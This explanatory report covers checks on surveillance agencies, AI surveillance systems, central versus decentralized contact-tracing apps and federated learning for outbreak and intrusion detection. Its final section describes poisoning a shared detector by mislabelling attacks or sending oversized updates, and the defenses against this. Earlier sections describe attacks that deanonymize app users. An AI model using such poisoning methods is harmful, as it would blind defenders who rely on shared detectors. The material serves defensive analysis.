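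PCLOB can examine classified programs in detail, but it can only give advice, and the president has shown that he can easily disable it. In January 2025 the White House asked two of its members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign and dismissed them when they did not, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Because the chair was already leaving, this left the board, designed for five people from both parties, with one Republican and no quorum. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue those it had already approved.

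A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were illegal and ordered the government to reinstate both members. On July 1, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It later put the appeal on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a similar case (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

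The staff could publish their Section 702 report in April 2026 only because the full board had approved the project in December 2024, a month before the dismissals. No quorum voted on the report. No Democratic member was there to question its conclusions or add a dissent, though it may well be accurate.

Secrecy also weakens Congress. In April 2026 the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, one from each party, asked the government to publish the surveillance court's March opinion within 15 days. The government still had not published it when Section 702 expired in June. The Cato Institute (2026), which had requested the FBI's records of violations, learned that it would receive the first 128 pages on August 15, two months too late for the debate over Section 702.

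| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | How the executive can weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court | Proposed rules and the violations that agencies report | All or part of the program | Report violations late or not at all |
| US privacy board | Classified material that agencies provide | Nothing, since it only advises | Dismiss members or leave seats empty |
| US Congress | Classified briefings and some court proceedings | The program, by changing the law or letting it expire | Keep court opinions secret |
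| Japan's commission | Applications, and operations it inspects | Collection and most operations against servers | Appoint compliant members or overuse the emergency exception |

An overseer is harder to disable if the government needs its approval to collect data. When the U.S. Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) lost its quorum, surveillance went on as before. If Japan's commission lost its members, officials could not lawfully start new collection that requires its consent, so the government would have a reason to fill the seats.

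### Central and fragmented surveillance

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems to see which features help governments act in authoritarian ways. It traces each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, using official documents, technical audits, news investigations and other public sources.

| System | Place | Use |
|---|---|---|
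| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines personal data to flag people as security threats |
| Sfera | Moscow | Recognizes faces in the metro |
| Lavender | Gaza | Recommends people as targets for the Israeli military |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places |
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car license plates |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looked for welfare fraud |

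The researchers found many of the harmful features in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected the two to differ greatly. They judged the Chinese and Russian systems the most centralized, and argue that such systems suit authoritarian uses because few institutions can veto what the executive does with them. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares, but by 2022 the police had used it to identify and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Officials in Zhengzhou similarly used health codes against bank depositors. Human checks can also become a formality. The Israeli military says that analysts verify Lavender's recommendations, but investigators reported that the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each and mainly checked that the target was male.

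Flock Safety's license plate readers have the opposite problem. Police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations run them separately in more than 6,000 American cities. Sania and colleagues found that this divided control makes the network hard to dismantle, because nobody has the authority to shut down all of it and responsibility is unclear. Police must enter a reason for each search, but these are often too vague for an audit to reveal much. The company has no way to detect abuse by its users.

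The study can't show whether central or fragmented systems lead to repression more often. It covers only six cases, none of them a cyber defense system, and leaves features that restrain abuse for later work. It also defines centralization partly as control by the executive, so it is unsurprising that the central systems had fewer checks on the executive. Flock is fragmented only in some respects, since one company supplies the cameras and the software that connects them. A legislature could regulate that company without dealing with thousands of camera owners.

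SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six that officials are known to have formally shut down. Amsterdam built the system and tested it in a pilot, where it performed worse than the existing method. Developers had also found it more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch. The city had published evidence that the system didn't work and, as its sole owner, could end it with a single decision.

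## Contact-tracing apps that kept data centrally or on phones

Japan's law keeps the content of messages away from officials. Governments faced a similar choice in 2020, when they built phone apps to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. France, Australia and Singapore chose apps that sent records of encounters to a central server, while Germany and Switzerland kept the records on people's phones. Britain and Norway began with central apps and replaced them with decentralized ones before the end of the year.

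All these countries wanted an app that did the same job on the same kinds of phone, but comparing them is an imperfect natural experiment. The designs were not assigned at random, and the countries also differed in how many people were infected and how many used the apps.

### How phones record an encounter

A phone running a contact-tracing app broadcasts a random-looking number, called an identifier, over short-range Bluetooth radio. Nearby phones store the identifier with the date and the signal strength, which roughly indicates distance. The phone switches to a new identifier about every 10 to 15 minutes, so a chain of shops with Bluetooth receivers can't easily follow a customer between branches.

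In a decentralized design, each phone makes its own identifiers. The best-known proposal is DP-3T, which Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020) set out in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*. In its simplest version, the phone starts with a random secret number, the seed, and calculates a new one each day:

SK(t) = H(SK(t − 1))

Here SK(t) is the seed for day t, and H is a hash function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone uses each day's seed to calculate that day's identifiers, 96 of them if each lasts 15 minutes, and broadcasts them in random order. Someone who picks up two of them can't tell that they came from the same phone. Anyone with the seed can calculate every identifier for that day and later days, but not for earlier ones.

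Apple and Google announced a similar system in April 2020 and built it into their phones' operating systems. It picks a new random seed each day, so one day's seed reveals nothing about the next. Health authorities built their own apps on it.

In a central design, the server makes the identifiers. The European consortium PEPP-PT proposed two such designs, ROBERT and NTK, in April 2020. Vaudenay (2020) recounts in *Centralized or Decentralized?* that DP-3T had started inside the same consortium, but its team left, complaining of a lack of transparency. Under ROBERT, a phone registers with the server and gets a permanent pseudonym. The server then sends it batches of identifiers, which only someone with the server's secret key can link to that pseudonym.

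### After a positive test

France used ROBERT from June 2020. Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, describe what happened when a user tested positive:

1. The health authority gave the user a code, which the user entered in the app.
2. The phone uploaded the identifiers it had received from other phones while the user was contagious.
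3. The server checked the code, worked out which pseudonyms the identifiers belonged to, and calculated each one's risk.
4. The server told those users that they were at risk, without giving the reason.

Under ROBERT, phones query the server for their exposure status. Under NTK, the server contacts people directly, so it must keep a way to reach each of them.

In DP-3T and the Apple and Google system, the user also needs authorization from a health authority, but the phone uploads its own seeds for the contagious days. The server publishes the seeds, and every other phone downloads them, recalculates the identifiers and compares them with those it has stored. If a phone finds enough close contact, it warns its owner, and nobody else learns of the match.

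Both designs have a server and depend on a health authority to keep out false reports, which is why the digital rights group EFF calls the Apple and Google system "(mostly) decentralized". The main difference is that in the central design an infected person's phone uploads the identifiers it received from other phones, while in the decentralized design it uploads the seeds used to generate the identifiers it sent.

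| Who is looking | Central design | Decentralized design |
|---|---|---|
| The server's operator | Can link any identifier to an account and see which accounts were near infected users | Sees the seeds of infected users, but not whom they met |
| Another user | Normally learns only of being at risk, but can test one person at a time with a dummy account | With a modified app, can see which encounter caused a warning, and often who was infected |
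| An eavesdropper with Bluetooth receivers | Learns little without the server's key, but can track every user with it | Can recognize and partly track infected users after they report, but learns little about others |

ROBERT's designers tried to hide who had met whom by having phones upload each identifier separately through an anonymous channel. Troncoso and colleagues argue that a server could still reconstruct the contacts. Vaudenay accepts that a powerful, dishonest operator might be able to do this, but points out that it would reveal only the contacts of people who had reported an infection, not a whole country's social network.

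### The risk to infected people

Vaudenay, a cryptographer at the Swiss university EPFL, where several of DP-3T's designers also worked, thought DP-3T's supporters had played down a serious weakness. Decentralized systems, he wrote, "put the anonymity of diagnosed people in high danger against anyone". A hotel could record each guest's name and identifier at check-in. If the server later published an infected guest's seed, the hotel could recalculate that guest's identifiers and find the matching name. A shop could do the same at the till, and a camera with a Bluetooth sensor could match identifiers to faces. Programmers had already demonstrated that the camera attack was feasible. The victims would never know, because the attacker only has to record Bluetooth signals and download a public list.

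A user of a central app can attack in a similar way by registering a dummy account and running it only near one target. If the account later received a warning, it would mean the target had tested positive. But ROBERT closes an account after a warning, so an attacker needs a new account for each infected person they identify, and the server can limit registrations. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), a survey of four tracing methods, also concludes that DP-3T protects an infected person's contacts better than the infected person.

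DP-3T's designers offered partial remedies. One version uses an unrelated seed for each identifier and publishes only a scrambled list, which makes infected users harder to track. Another splits each identifier into pieces, so a receiver must collect several broadcasts to reconstruct it. The team calculated that a phone within 5 meters would succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time in a five-minute encounter, and an ordinary receiver 16 meters away less than 1 percent of the time. Splitting identifiers would do little against a receiver at a hotel's front desk, where guests stand close by for several minutes.

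Vaudenay declined to call either design more private overall. He thought theft of the central key would be disastrous but very hard to carry out, while attacks on infected users were easy but revealed limited information. This comparison is fair for outside attackers, but it understates the danger of misuse by a government that runs the server, because it doesn't have to steal the key.

### False warnings

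An attacker could also make an app useless by flooding it with false warnings. *ROBERT*, the specification by the French institute Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC, argues that fully decentralized designs struggle to resist malicious users. Morio and colleagues, however, judged ROBERT more vulnerable to attempts to alarm many people at once. They built mathematical models of the French app, the German app and the original DP-3T proposal, then searched them for attacks with a program called Tamarin and found 27 attack patterns.

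Under ROBERT, a dishonest user who tests positive can upload identifiers that accomplices collected across a city, and the server will treat the people those identifiers belong to as contacts. Under DP-3T, the user has to upload seeds, and nobody can work out a stranger's seed from the identifiers it produces. The attacker therefore has to get signals to the victims' phones before reporting the infection, for instance with a powerful antenna.

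Vaudenay describes a way around this. A group could load the same seeds onto all its members' phones, so that one member's positive test would send a warning to everyone any of them had been near. A central server could at least reject an implausibly long list of contacts. Tamarin shows which attacks are possible, not how likely or expensive they are. One of the researchers, Dennis Jackson, had also worked on DP-3T. The case for the decentralized design is stronger on false warnings, but the design is still vulnerable to them.

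Someone who took control of the server could suppress warnings under either design, by ignoring uploads or failing to publish seeds. Troncoso and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on the server to process uploads and publish seeds, although it doesn't rely on the server to protect anyone's privacy.

### England and Wales

The best evidence that these apps slowed the epidemic comes from England and Wales, which launched an app using the Apple and Google system in September 2020. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) studied the app's first three months in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*. About 16.5 million people, 28 percent of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6 percent of the people it warned later tested positive, similar to the 6.9 percent of close contacts whom human tracers found.

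The researchers estimated the app's effect in two ways. The first combined the number of warnings, the share of warned people who were infected, the timing and a guess at how well people kept to quarantine, and gave an estimate of 284,000 cases prevented (range 108,000 to 450,000). The second compared neighboring districts that had similar infection rates before the launch but different numbers of users, and gave an estimate of 594,000 cases prevented (range 317,000 to 914,000). There were 1.9 million actual cases in the period.

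Both estimates have weak points. The first assumes that quarantine prevented 61 percent of onward infections, although in one survey only 11 percent of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly. The second could include the effects of people's caution as well as those of the app. Districts where many people later used the app already had different infection rates from other districts before it existed. Matching districts by their earlier rates removed this difference, but their residents may still have differed in other ways.

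An update in late October 2020 created an accidental experiment that strengthens the case. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) report in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* that the update made the app send 2.9 times as many warnings per infected user, and that the app's estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. They estimate that the app prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year, though the number of cases could be as low as 450,000. Some of the team worked for the agency responsible for the app. But several of the researchers in both studies worked at Oxford's Big Data Institute, which had originally advised the health service to build a central app, so they had no obvious reason to favor the decentralized design.

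### Australia and Norway

Australia's central app, COVIDSafe, did much worse. *Learning from the initial deployment of digital contact tracing apps* (Poletto and Boëlle, 2022) discusses its results in New South Wales between May and November 2020. Of 619 people with Covid-19, 137 had used the app. Health staff judged 79 of the 205 contacts it suggested to be close contacts. Human tracers had missed only 17 of those 79, and had found more than 25,300 contacts themselves. All 17 finished quarantine without a positive test. Selby (2021) reports that officials later told the Senate the app had found no new contacts in 2021.

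The central design let health staff check each suggested contact before telling anyone to quarantine. They rejected most of them, including neighbors on the other side of an apartment wall and people in separate cars at a testing site. But checking took time, and speed was supposed to be the app's main advantage. The British app skipped this step and automatically told people to quarantine, so nobody knows how many of its warnings were similar mistakes.

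Vaudenay had predicted that privacy-conscious people would report infections less readily under a decentralized design, because reporting could expose them. Kendall and colleagues estimate that only 40 to 55 percent of infected users in England and Wales let the app warn their contacts. In New South Wales, staff obtained data from 92 users and only three refused. The difference fits the prediction, but the Australians were asked by a health worker in an interview, which makes it harder to refuse.

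Norway's first app, Smittestopp, sent both Bluetooth records and GPS locations to a central server. It was among the most alarming apps Amnesty International examined, because it tracked users live or nearly so. In June 2020 the country's data protection authority announced that it intended to ban the collection. EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020) gives the reasons. Only about 14 percent of people aged 16 and over used the app, infections were few, and the health institute had not shown that it needed GPS data. Contact warnings worked in only three test municipalities, yet the app collected data from users everywhere.

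The Norwegian Institute of Public Health stopped the Smittestopp app and deleted the data. The institute's director, Camilla Stoltenberg, complained in *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* that this would leave Norway with "poorer preparedness". The regulator could halt the system because it had the power to forbid collection, a power the American privacy board lacks.

Researchers kept anonymized daily totals from the app, which show how central data can improve contact detection. In *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) analyzed 26 million contacts among some 545,000 phones. One iPhone detected another nearby only 54 percent of the time. But because the server received reports from both phones, it could identify a contact if either one had detected the other, which raised the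 rate to 1 − 0.46², or 79 percent. A decentralized app cannot combine reports this way, because it can warn people only if their own phones received the infected person's identifiers.

Elmokashfi and colleagues also estimated that at least 11 percent of close contacts were between people who probably didn't know each other, such as passengers on a bus, so human tracers would have missed them. The researchers worked at Simula, which had built the app. They had no infection data, so their results don't show that the app prevented any illness. They expect the Apple and Google system to detect phones at least as well, but nobody has been able to check this in a working national app because the system hides the necessary data. Health agencies could still collect some totals, and Apple and Google later added a way to gather them privately.

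### Police access in Singapore

Singapore's app, TraceTogether, also used a central design. From at least mid-2020, several ministers gave assurances that its data would be used only to trace Covid-19 contacts, an opposition politician recalled in a speech (Workers' Party, 2021). In November the government made 70 percent participation a condition for easing restrictions further. Opposition leader Pritam Singh told parliament that participation had been around 50 percent in early December and reportedly reached 70 percent on December 21 (Singh, 2021).

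Two weeks later, on January 4, 2021, a minister of state, Desmond Tan, told parliament that the police could obtain "any data, including TraceTogether (TT) data, for criminal investigations" (Tan, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The next day another minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that investigators had used the data once, in a murder case (Baharudin, *Straits Times*, 2021). By then 78 percent of residents were taking part, according to Mothership (2021). Balakrishnan said he had forgotten about the criminal procedure law when he gave his assurances.

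Singapore's government wrote "We acknowledge our error" in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, a statement dated January 8, 2021, and now on the site of its digital ministry, MDDI. In February it introduced an urgent bill to limit police use of the data to serious offenses. The American think tank CSIS noted in *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* that the police power also covered the country's check-in system and a tracing device for migrant workers.

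Using the data in a murder investigation was apparently legal and far milder than turning depositors' health codes red, but it went beyond the purpose ministers had given when they pressed people to join. Nobody had to alter the app or pass a new law, because a general police power already covered any data the government could get.

The police could not have used a decentralized app's server in this way, since it holds no record of who met whom, but they could still have seized a suspect's phone. Vaudenay imagines a burglary in which a Bluetooth sensor records the burglar's identifier, and the police then search suspects' phones for the matching seed. A decentralized app makes this easier because it keeps its own seeds for about two weeks, whereas a centralized app can delete identifiers once it has used them. But the police would have to seize the right phone, so they could learn much less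 this way than from a server that covers most of the population.

### Separating the design from the circumstances

At least four differences besides where the data was kept could explain why Britain's app succeeded and Australia's failed, so the comparison does not show that decentralized apps work better.

Both people in an encounter need the app for it to be recorded, so uptake has an outsized effect. If a share u of the population uses the app and phones detect 80 percent of encounters between users, the app records about 0.8 × u² of all encounters. That is 4 percent at the 22 percent uptake among infected people in New South Wales, 6 percent at Britain's 28 percent, and 49 percent at Singapore's 78 percent. Users cluster among friends and colleagues, so the figures are probably higher at low uptake. Even a small share can matter in a growing epidemic, because each infection the app prevents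 would have led to others.

The state of the epidemic mattered too. Tracers in New South Wales had few cases and found more than 40 contacts for each one, which left the app little to add, while British tracers found fewer than two per case. Poletto and Boëlle conclude that such differences make direct comparison extremely hard. COVIDSafe might have been more useful in Britain that winter, and the British app would probably have found very little in Sydney.

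Central apps worked poorly on iPhones because of Apple's restrictions, not because they stored data centrally. An iPhone limits what an ordinary app can do over Bluetooth when it isn't open on the screen. Apple and Google's own system avoided this problem because it ran as part of the operating system. Australian health staff complained that COVIDSafe missed contacts on iPhones and worked poorly in the background, and Britain abandoned its first app, which was also central, partly because of the same fault.

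Trust is harder to separate from design, because design may affect trust. Digital Health's *Norway forced to backtrack on mass surveillance track and trace app* links low uptake in Norway to privacy worries. But Singapore had the highest participation of all with a central app, after tying it to the end of restrictions. Millions of British people used a decentralized app, at first without such pressure.

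Other evaluations don't settle which design works better. Canada's decentralized app prevented at most 10,894 infections in six provinces between March and July 2021, according to *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*. A systematic review, *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*, found 37 relevant studies, but 24 were modeling exercises. The British results show that a health service can get a useful warning system without collecting a list of who met whom, though they don't show that a central app with the same uptake and equally good access to the phones would have done worse.

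The finding about misuse is firmer, because it follows from what each server stores and doesn't depend on comparing epidemics.

### The power of Apple and Google

Apps that kept data on phones were still subject to central control, because Apple and Google decided which apps could use their system and what those apps could learn from it. Vaudenay noted that the companies' choice made apps that stored data centrally "hardly possible". France still released one, which people downloaded more than 12 million times, but most of Europe accepted the companies' terms. Many privacy experts welcomed this, although it meant that two American companies had overruled elected governments on a question of public health.

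Apple and Google also settled smaller questions. DP-3T's designers recommended changing the seed every two or four hours, which would make infected users harder to track, but the companies chose once a day. Until December 2020 their system did not run on older iPhones, so people who couldn't afford a newer one got no warnings. Health authorities could request changes to either decision but could not make the changes themselves.

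The operating system also handles every identifier a phone sends or receives, so an app can't hide them from it. Nothing suggests that Apple or Google collected these records, but either could in principle have changed its software to do so, and so could an intruder who took control of its updates. As with SolarWinds, the users kept their own data but still depended on a common supplier. A government that chooses this design protects its citizens' contacts from its own police and from thieves who break into its server, but it must trust two companies it doesn't control.

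## How much detection is lost when data stay apart

Norway's contact-tracing server detected more encounters than a single phone could, because it combined the reports from both phones. Statisticians have calculated how much of this kind of advantage remains when each participant sends a summary instead of its data. Other researchers have trained detectors on pooled and on separated data and compared the results. The calculations are exact but rest on simplifying assumptions, and the experiments use recorded data that may not resemble the data a national system would receive.

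### Ten regions and one outbreak

Imagine a country with ten regions, each expecting 100 cases of a disease a week. Weekly counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10, the square root of 100. Each region raises an alarm if it counts more than 130 cases, three standard deviations above normal. In an ordinary week, the chance that at least one of the ten raises a false alarm is about 1.3 percent.

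Now suppose cases rise by 10 percent everywhere. Each region then averages 110 cases, still well below the alarm threshold of 130, and the chance that any of the ten raises an alarm is about 25 percent. A national agency that adds up the counts sees an average of 1,000 cases in an ordinary week, with a standard deviation of only 32 because chance variations in different regions partly cancel out. It can therefore set its threshold at 1,070 and keep the same false-alarm rate of 1.3 percent. The 10 percent increase brings the national average to 1,100 cases, and the agency detects the rise about 82 percent of the time.

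The result reverses if the outbreak adds 40 cases in a single region. That region's expected count rises to 140, and the local rule catches the outbreak about 80 percent of the time. The expected national total rises only to about 1,040, so the agency catches it about 18 percent of the time.

Pooling helps detect faint signals spread over many places, but a total can hide a strong signal in one place. A country can use both rules if it makes each slightly stricter. Pooling in this example requires only ten numbers a week, so no region has to send patient records.

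The regions could send even less. Each could report only whether its count exceeded 110, and the agency could raise an alarm if at least five counts exceeded it. This rule would catch the widespread rise 62 percent of the time, far more often than separate local alarms. All the rules below have a false-alarm rate of about 1.3 percent.

| Rule | What each region sends | Chance of detecting a 10% rise everywhere | Chance of detecting 40 extra cases in one region |
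|---|---|---|---|
| Any region above 130 | Alarms only | 25% | 80% |
| At least five regions above 110 | A yes or no | 62% | 4% |
| National total above 1,070 | Its count | 82% | 18% |
| National total above 1,078, or any region above 132 | Its count | 76% | 76% |

### What a summary leaves out

Engineers have studied such arrangements since long before federated learning. They call detection centralized if sensors send their full readings to a "fusion center" and decentralized if they send simplified ones, as *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) explains. In *Decentralized Sequential Composite Hypothesis Test Based on One-Bit Communication* (2015), each sensor sends a single yes or no, but only when it has gathered enough evidence. In simulations, this came close to the centralized test with far less communication, and it did much better than sending one-bit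 reports on a fixed schedule.

The best test depends on how many places have a problem. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares a test that combines the deviations from all places with one that uses only the largest deviation. If only one of 10,000 places has a problem, the combined test needs a deviation of roughly 10 standard deviations to detect it, while the largest-deviation test needs roughly 4.3. The combined test is close to the best possible once about 100 places have a problem, and the largest-deviation test is best when fewer than about ten do. These figures ignore constant factors, so they are only rough.

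Each place can look for a very large deviation on its own, provided that all of them agree on a threshold. To detect moderate deviations, a center can count how many places have moderately high readings and compare that count with the number expected by chance. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* analyzes this test, which works without anyone knowing in advance how many places have a problem, but someone has to see the readings from all of them.

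Some loss is unavoidable if each site sends only one number about many measurements. A hospital may track hundreds of symptoms without knowing which will rise. If it reports only how unusual its week was, the center can't tell whether two hospitals are both seeing more rashes or one has rashes and the other has coughs. Vuursteen, van der Vaart and colleagues (2023) calculated this loss in *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies*, measuring a signal's strength by its squared size. With 100 sites and many measurements, a center that pools the data can detect a signal 100 times weaker than one site could detect alone. If it combines one number from each site instead, the signal can be at most about 10 times weaker, the square root of the gain from pooling.

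The loss comes from combining many measurements into one number. In the same model, a hospital that sent a separate total for each symptom would avoid this loss without sharing its patients' records.

### Outbreak alerts without shared counts

American hospitals and insurers are often unwilling to share even total counts, which could reveal their market share. In *Federated Epidemic Surveillance*, Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder (2023) tested a method that doesn't require sharing them. Each site compares its latest count with its own recent counts and calculates a p-value, the probability of a count at least that high if there were no surge. The site sends only the p-value to a center, which combines those from all sites.

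Stouffer's method combines p-values by converting each one into a number of standard deviations and adding these up. In the ten-region example this would lose no detection power, because adding the deviations of ten equal regions gives the same answer as adding their counts. But real sites differ in size, and small counts don't follow the bell curve that the method assumes.

Lyu and colleagues used two sets of Covid-19 data from 2020 to 2023. They combined hospitals' admissions into alerts for counties, and counties' insurance claims into alerts for states. They treated alerts from the pooled counts as correct and measured how many could be reproduced from the p-values, requiring at least 90 percent of the alerts raised from the p-values to be correct. For hospital admissions, the p-values reproduced 95 percent of the pooled alerts, or 99 percent when larger hospitals were given more weight.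 For insurance claims, they reproduced 76 percent without weights and 94 percent with them. The largest single site reproduced only 62 percent in each case.

Most of the loss in the insurance data therefore came from ignoring the sites' sizes, which a health agency could easily correct. The sizes don't have to be current, since weights that the researchers updated only every 12 weeks still helped. An agency would also have to choose the right method, since Stouffer's worked best for hospital admissions and Fisher's method worked best for insurance claims. The researchers judged the p-values by how well they matched the pooled counts, so the results show how much detection is lost by decentralizing, not how many outbreaks either approach would catch.

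### Models trained across hospitals

Combining p-values is enough to detect a rise in cases, but recognizing a disease or an attack from many clues usually takes a trained model. Federated learning builds one in many rounds. In each round, a server sends the shared model to the sites, each site trains it on its own data, and the server averages the resulting changes.

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) reviewed 160 studies with 8,149 comparisons. Training on pooled data beat decentralized training in 78 percent of the accuracy comparisons, but in only 51 percent of those that measured how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. This suggests that decentralized models rank patients about as well but are worse at setting the threshold for raising an alarm. Decentralized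 training beat training at a single site in 83 percent of the accuracy comparisons.

When both pooled and decentralized models scored at least 80 percent, the pooled model's typical advantage was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. But in up to 18 percent of comparisons, only the pooled model reached 80 percent. Where those comparisons measured the share of real cases detected, the median gap was 16 points. Diniz and colleagues think that combining sites can dilute the signs of rare conditions. That is a serious weakness for a warning system, which exists mainly to detect rare events. However, most of the studies were about diagnosis rather than outbreaks, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

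How much a site gains from federated learning depends on its size and on how similar it is to the other sites. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used records of 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in five countries. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who develops a condition above one who doesn't. For tuberculosis, the best federated model scored 0.844, compared with 0.848 for pooled training and 0.831 for training at each site alone. Haiti's site, which had more than half the patients, gained almost nothing. When the researchers created artificial sites that differed greatly from one another, training alone worked better than federated learning.

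*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) studied 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated learning raised the average AUC by about 0.06 for a neural network but by only 0.002 for a simpler statistical model. Here too, the gains were concentrated in small hospitals, those with fewer than 500 patients.

A model trained only on a large hospital's own data may do well until the hospital's patients change. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* compared models from two hospital centers. For predicting long stays in intensive care, the first center's model scored 0.90 on its own patients and 0.82 at the second center. The second center's model scored 0.89 on its own patients and 0.79 at the first. A federated model scored 0.90 at the first center and 0.87 at the second. Performing well across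 sites may be the most important advantage of sharing for a defensive system, because a threat at one site may later reach another.

### Intrusion detectors with uneven data

Computer networks differ more than hospitals do, since one company may face mostly password guessing and another mostly floods of traffic. *Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection* (Azad and Atkison, 2026) recreated these differences with CICIDS2017, a public dataset of 2.8 million network connections recorded over five days. It divided the data among six simulated networks so that most examples of each main attack type went to a single network. The detectors had to sort traffic into eight classes, one of them harmless.

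The researchers scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. They averaged F1 over the eight classes so that rare attacks counted as much as common ones.

| Training | Each network's own traffic | Traffic from all networks | Other networks' traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.796 | 0.684 | Not reported |
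| Federated averaging | 0.718 | 0.687 | Not reported |
| Federated, then adapted to each network | 0.832 | 0.639 | 0.578 |
| Each network alone | 0.829 | 0.591 | 0.528 |

On traffic from all networks, federated averaging did no worse than pooling. On each network's own traffic it was the worst of the four methods, while training separately did better than pooling because each detector could specialize in the attacks most common on its network. But these specialized detectors did badly against attacks that had mainly hit other networks. A network therefore has a strong reason to share if it expects new attackers, and little reason otherwise.

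The adapted detectors, which performed best on their own networks, still missed 44 percent of botnet traffic (traffic from computers that a hacker controls remotely). They also mistook about 0.6 percent of harmless connections for attacks, or roughly 2,000 in the test. At that rate, a network with a million harmless connections a day would get about 6,000 false alarms daily.

Averaging works poorly with uneven data because each site's training fits the model to its own traffic, and sites with more data get more weight. In *Federated Learning in the Wild*, Doriguzzi-Corin, Cretti and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case by giving each of 15 participants one type of DDoS attack, which floods a target with traffic. The smallest participant had 323 training examples and the largest had nearly 1.5 million, so when both took part in a round, federated averaging gave the largest about 4,600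 times as much weight.

Federated averaging scored a mean F1 of 0.889 over the 15 attacks, but only 0.56 on an attack that differed technically from most of the others. One alternative method had a mean of 0.856 but almost completely missed the smallest participant's attack, scoring 0.02. Another method, FLAD, scored 0.978 on average and at least 0.95 on every attack. Participants report how well the shared model works on their data, and FLAD gives more training to those where it works badly. Doriguzzi-Corin helped to invent FLAD, so an independent test would be valuable. The experiment did not include a model trained on pooled data, so it can't show how much detection federated learning lost overall. It does show that much of the loss from federated averaging is avoidable.

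The choice of measure also affects how large the loss looks. *AndroIDS* (2025) tested detectors of malicious activity on Android phones. Pooled training was 97.2 percent accurate. Federated training was 96.5 percent accurate when the participants had similar data and 92.9 percent when each had mostly one kind. The drop in accuracy thus came mostly from uneven data, but F1 fell about five points from separation alone and another three or four from unevenness.

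### Why benchmark traffic can mislead

These intrusion detection results come from recordings of attacks that researchers staged. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that other researchers found errors in how CICIDS2017 divides traffic into connections and labels them, and that correcting the errors changes detectors' scores substantially. The paper starts from the corrected version and removes duplicates and contradictory labels, which leaves only 736 botnet connections and 104 attacks on websites. Azad and Atkison removed duplicates from the original version and had 367 website attacks in their test data alone. Their scores for rare attacks may therefore be weak evidence of how well federated learning detects such attacks.

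Even with perfect labels, a detector can score well by learning the quirks of one recording, because the training and test data come from the same five days and the same attack tools. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reviews the field and finds that most widely used benchmarks have flaws, which correlate strongly with poor performance in real networks. *Expectations Versus Reality* (2024) warns that a detector specialized for one dataset can do much worse on another.

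The comparisons between pooled and federated training are somewhat more reliable than the scores, because both kinds of detector train on the same flawed data. But the researchers also made up the differences between participants' data. Nobody knows whether real ministries or utilities differ as much as Azad and Atkison's six networks, and the amount of detection lost depends heavily on how much they differ.

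### Poisoned updates

An intruder who controls one participant can corrupt the shared model. The simplest method is to mislabel attacks as harmless in that participant's training data, so that its update trains the model to classify them as harmless. The intruder can also send a false update large enough to dominate the average, just as one captured monitor can distort averaged readings.

*PoCQ* (2026) summarizes rules for combining updates that are more robust than averaging. A server can take the median, discard extreme values, or choose the update closest to its neighbors. It can also compare each update with one it produces itself by training on a small set of clean data. These rules require one party to see every update, and some require it to know how many participants are malicious. *FedLAD* (2025) adds that such defenses weaken as the share of malicious participants grows, and a malicious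 majority can overwhelm them.

An honest majority is not a safe assumption if the participants all run the same software or let the same AI agent manage their training. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its design for a fleet of cars, where hacked vehicles could make a shared detector more likely to miss attacks.

Robust rules can also defeat the purpose of sharing. The first company to see a new kind of attack will send an unusual update, and a server that discards unusual updates may discard it before other companies can benefit from it.

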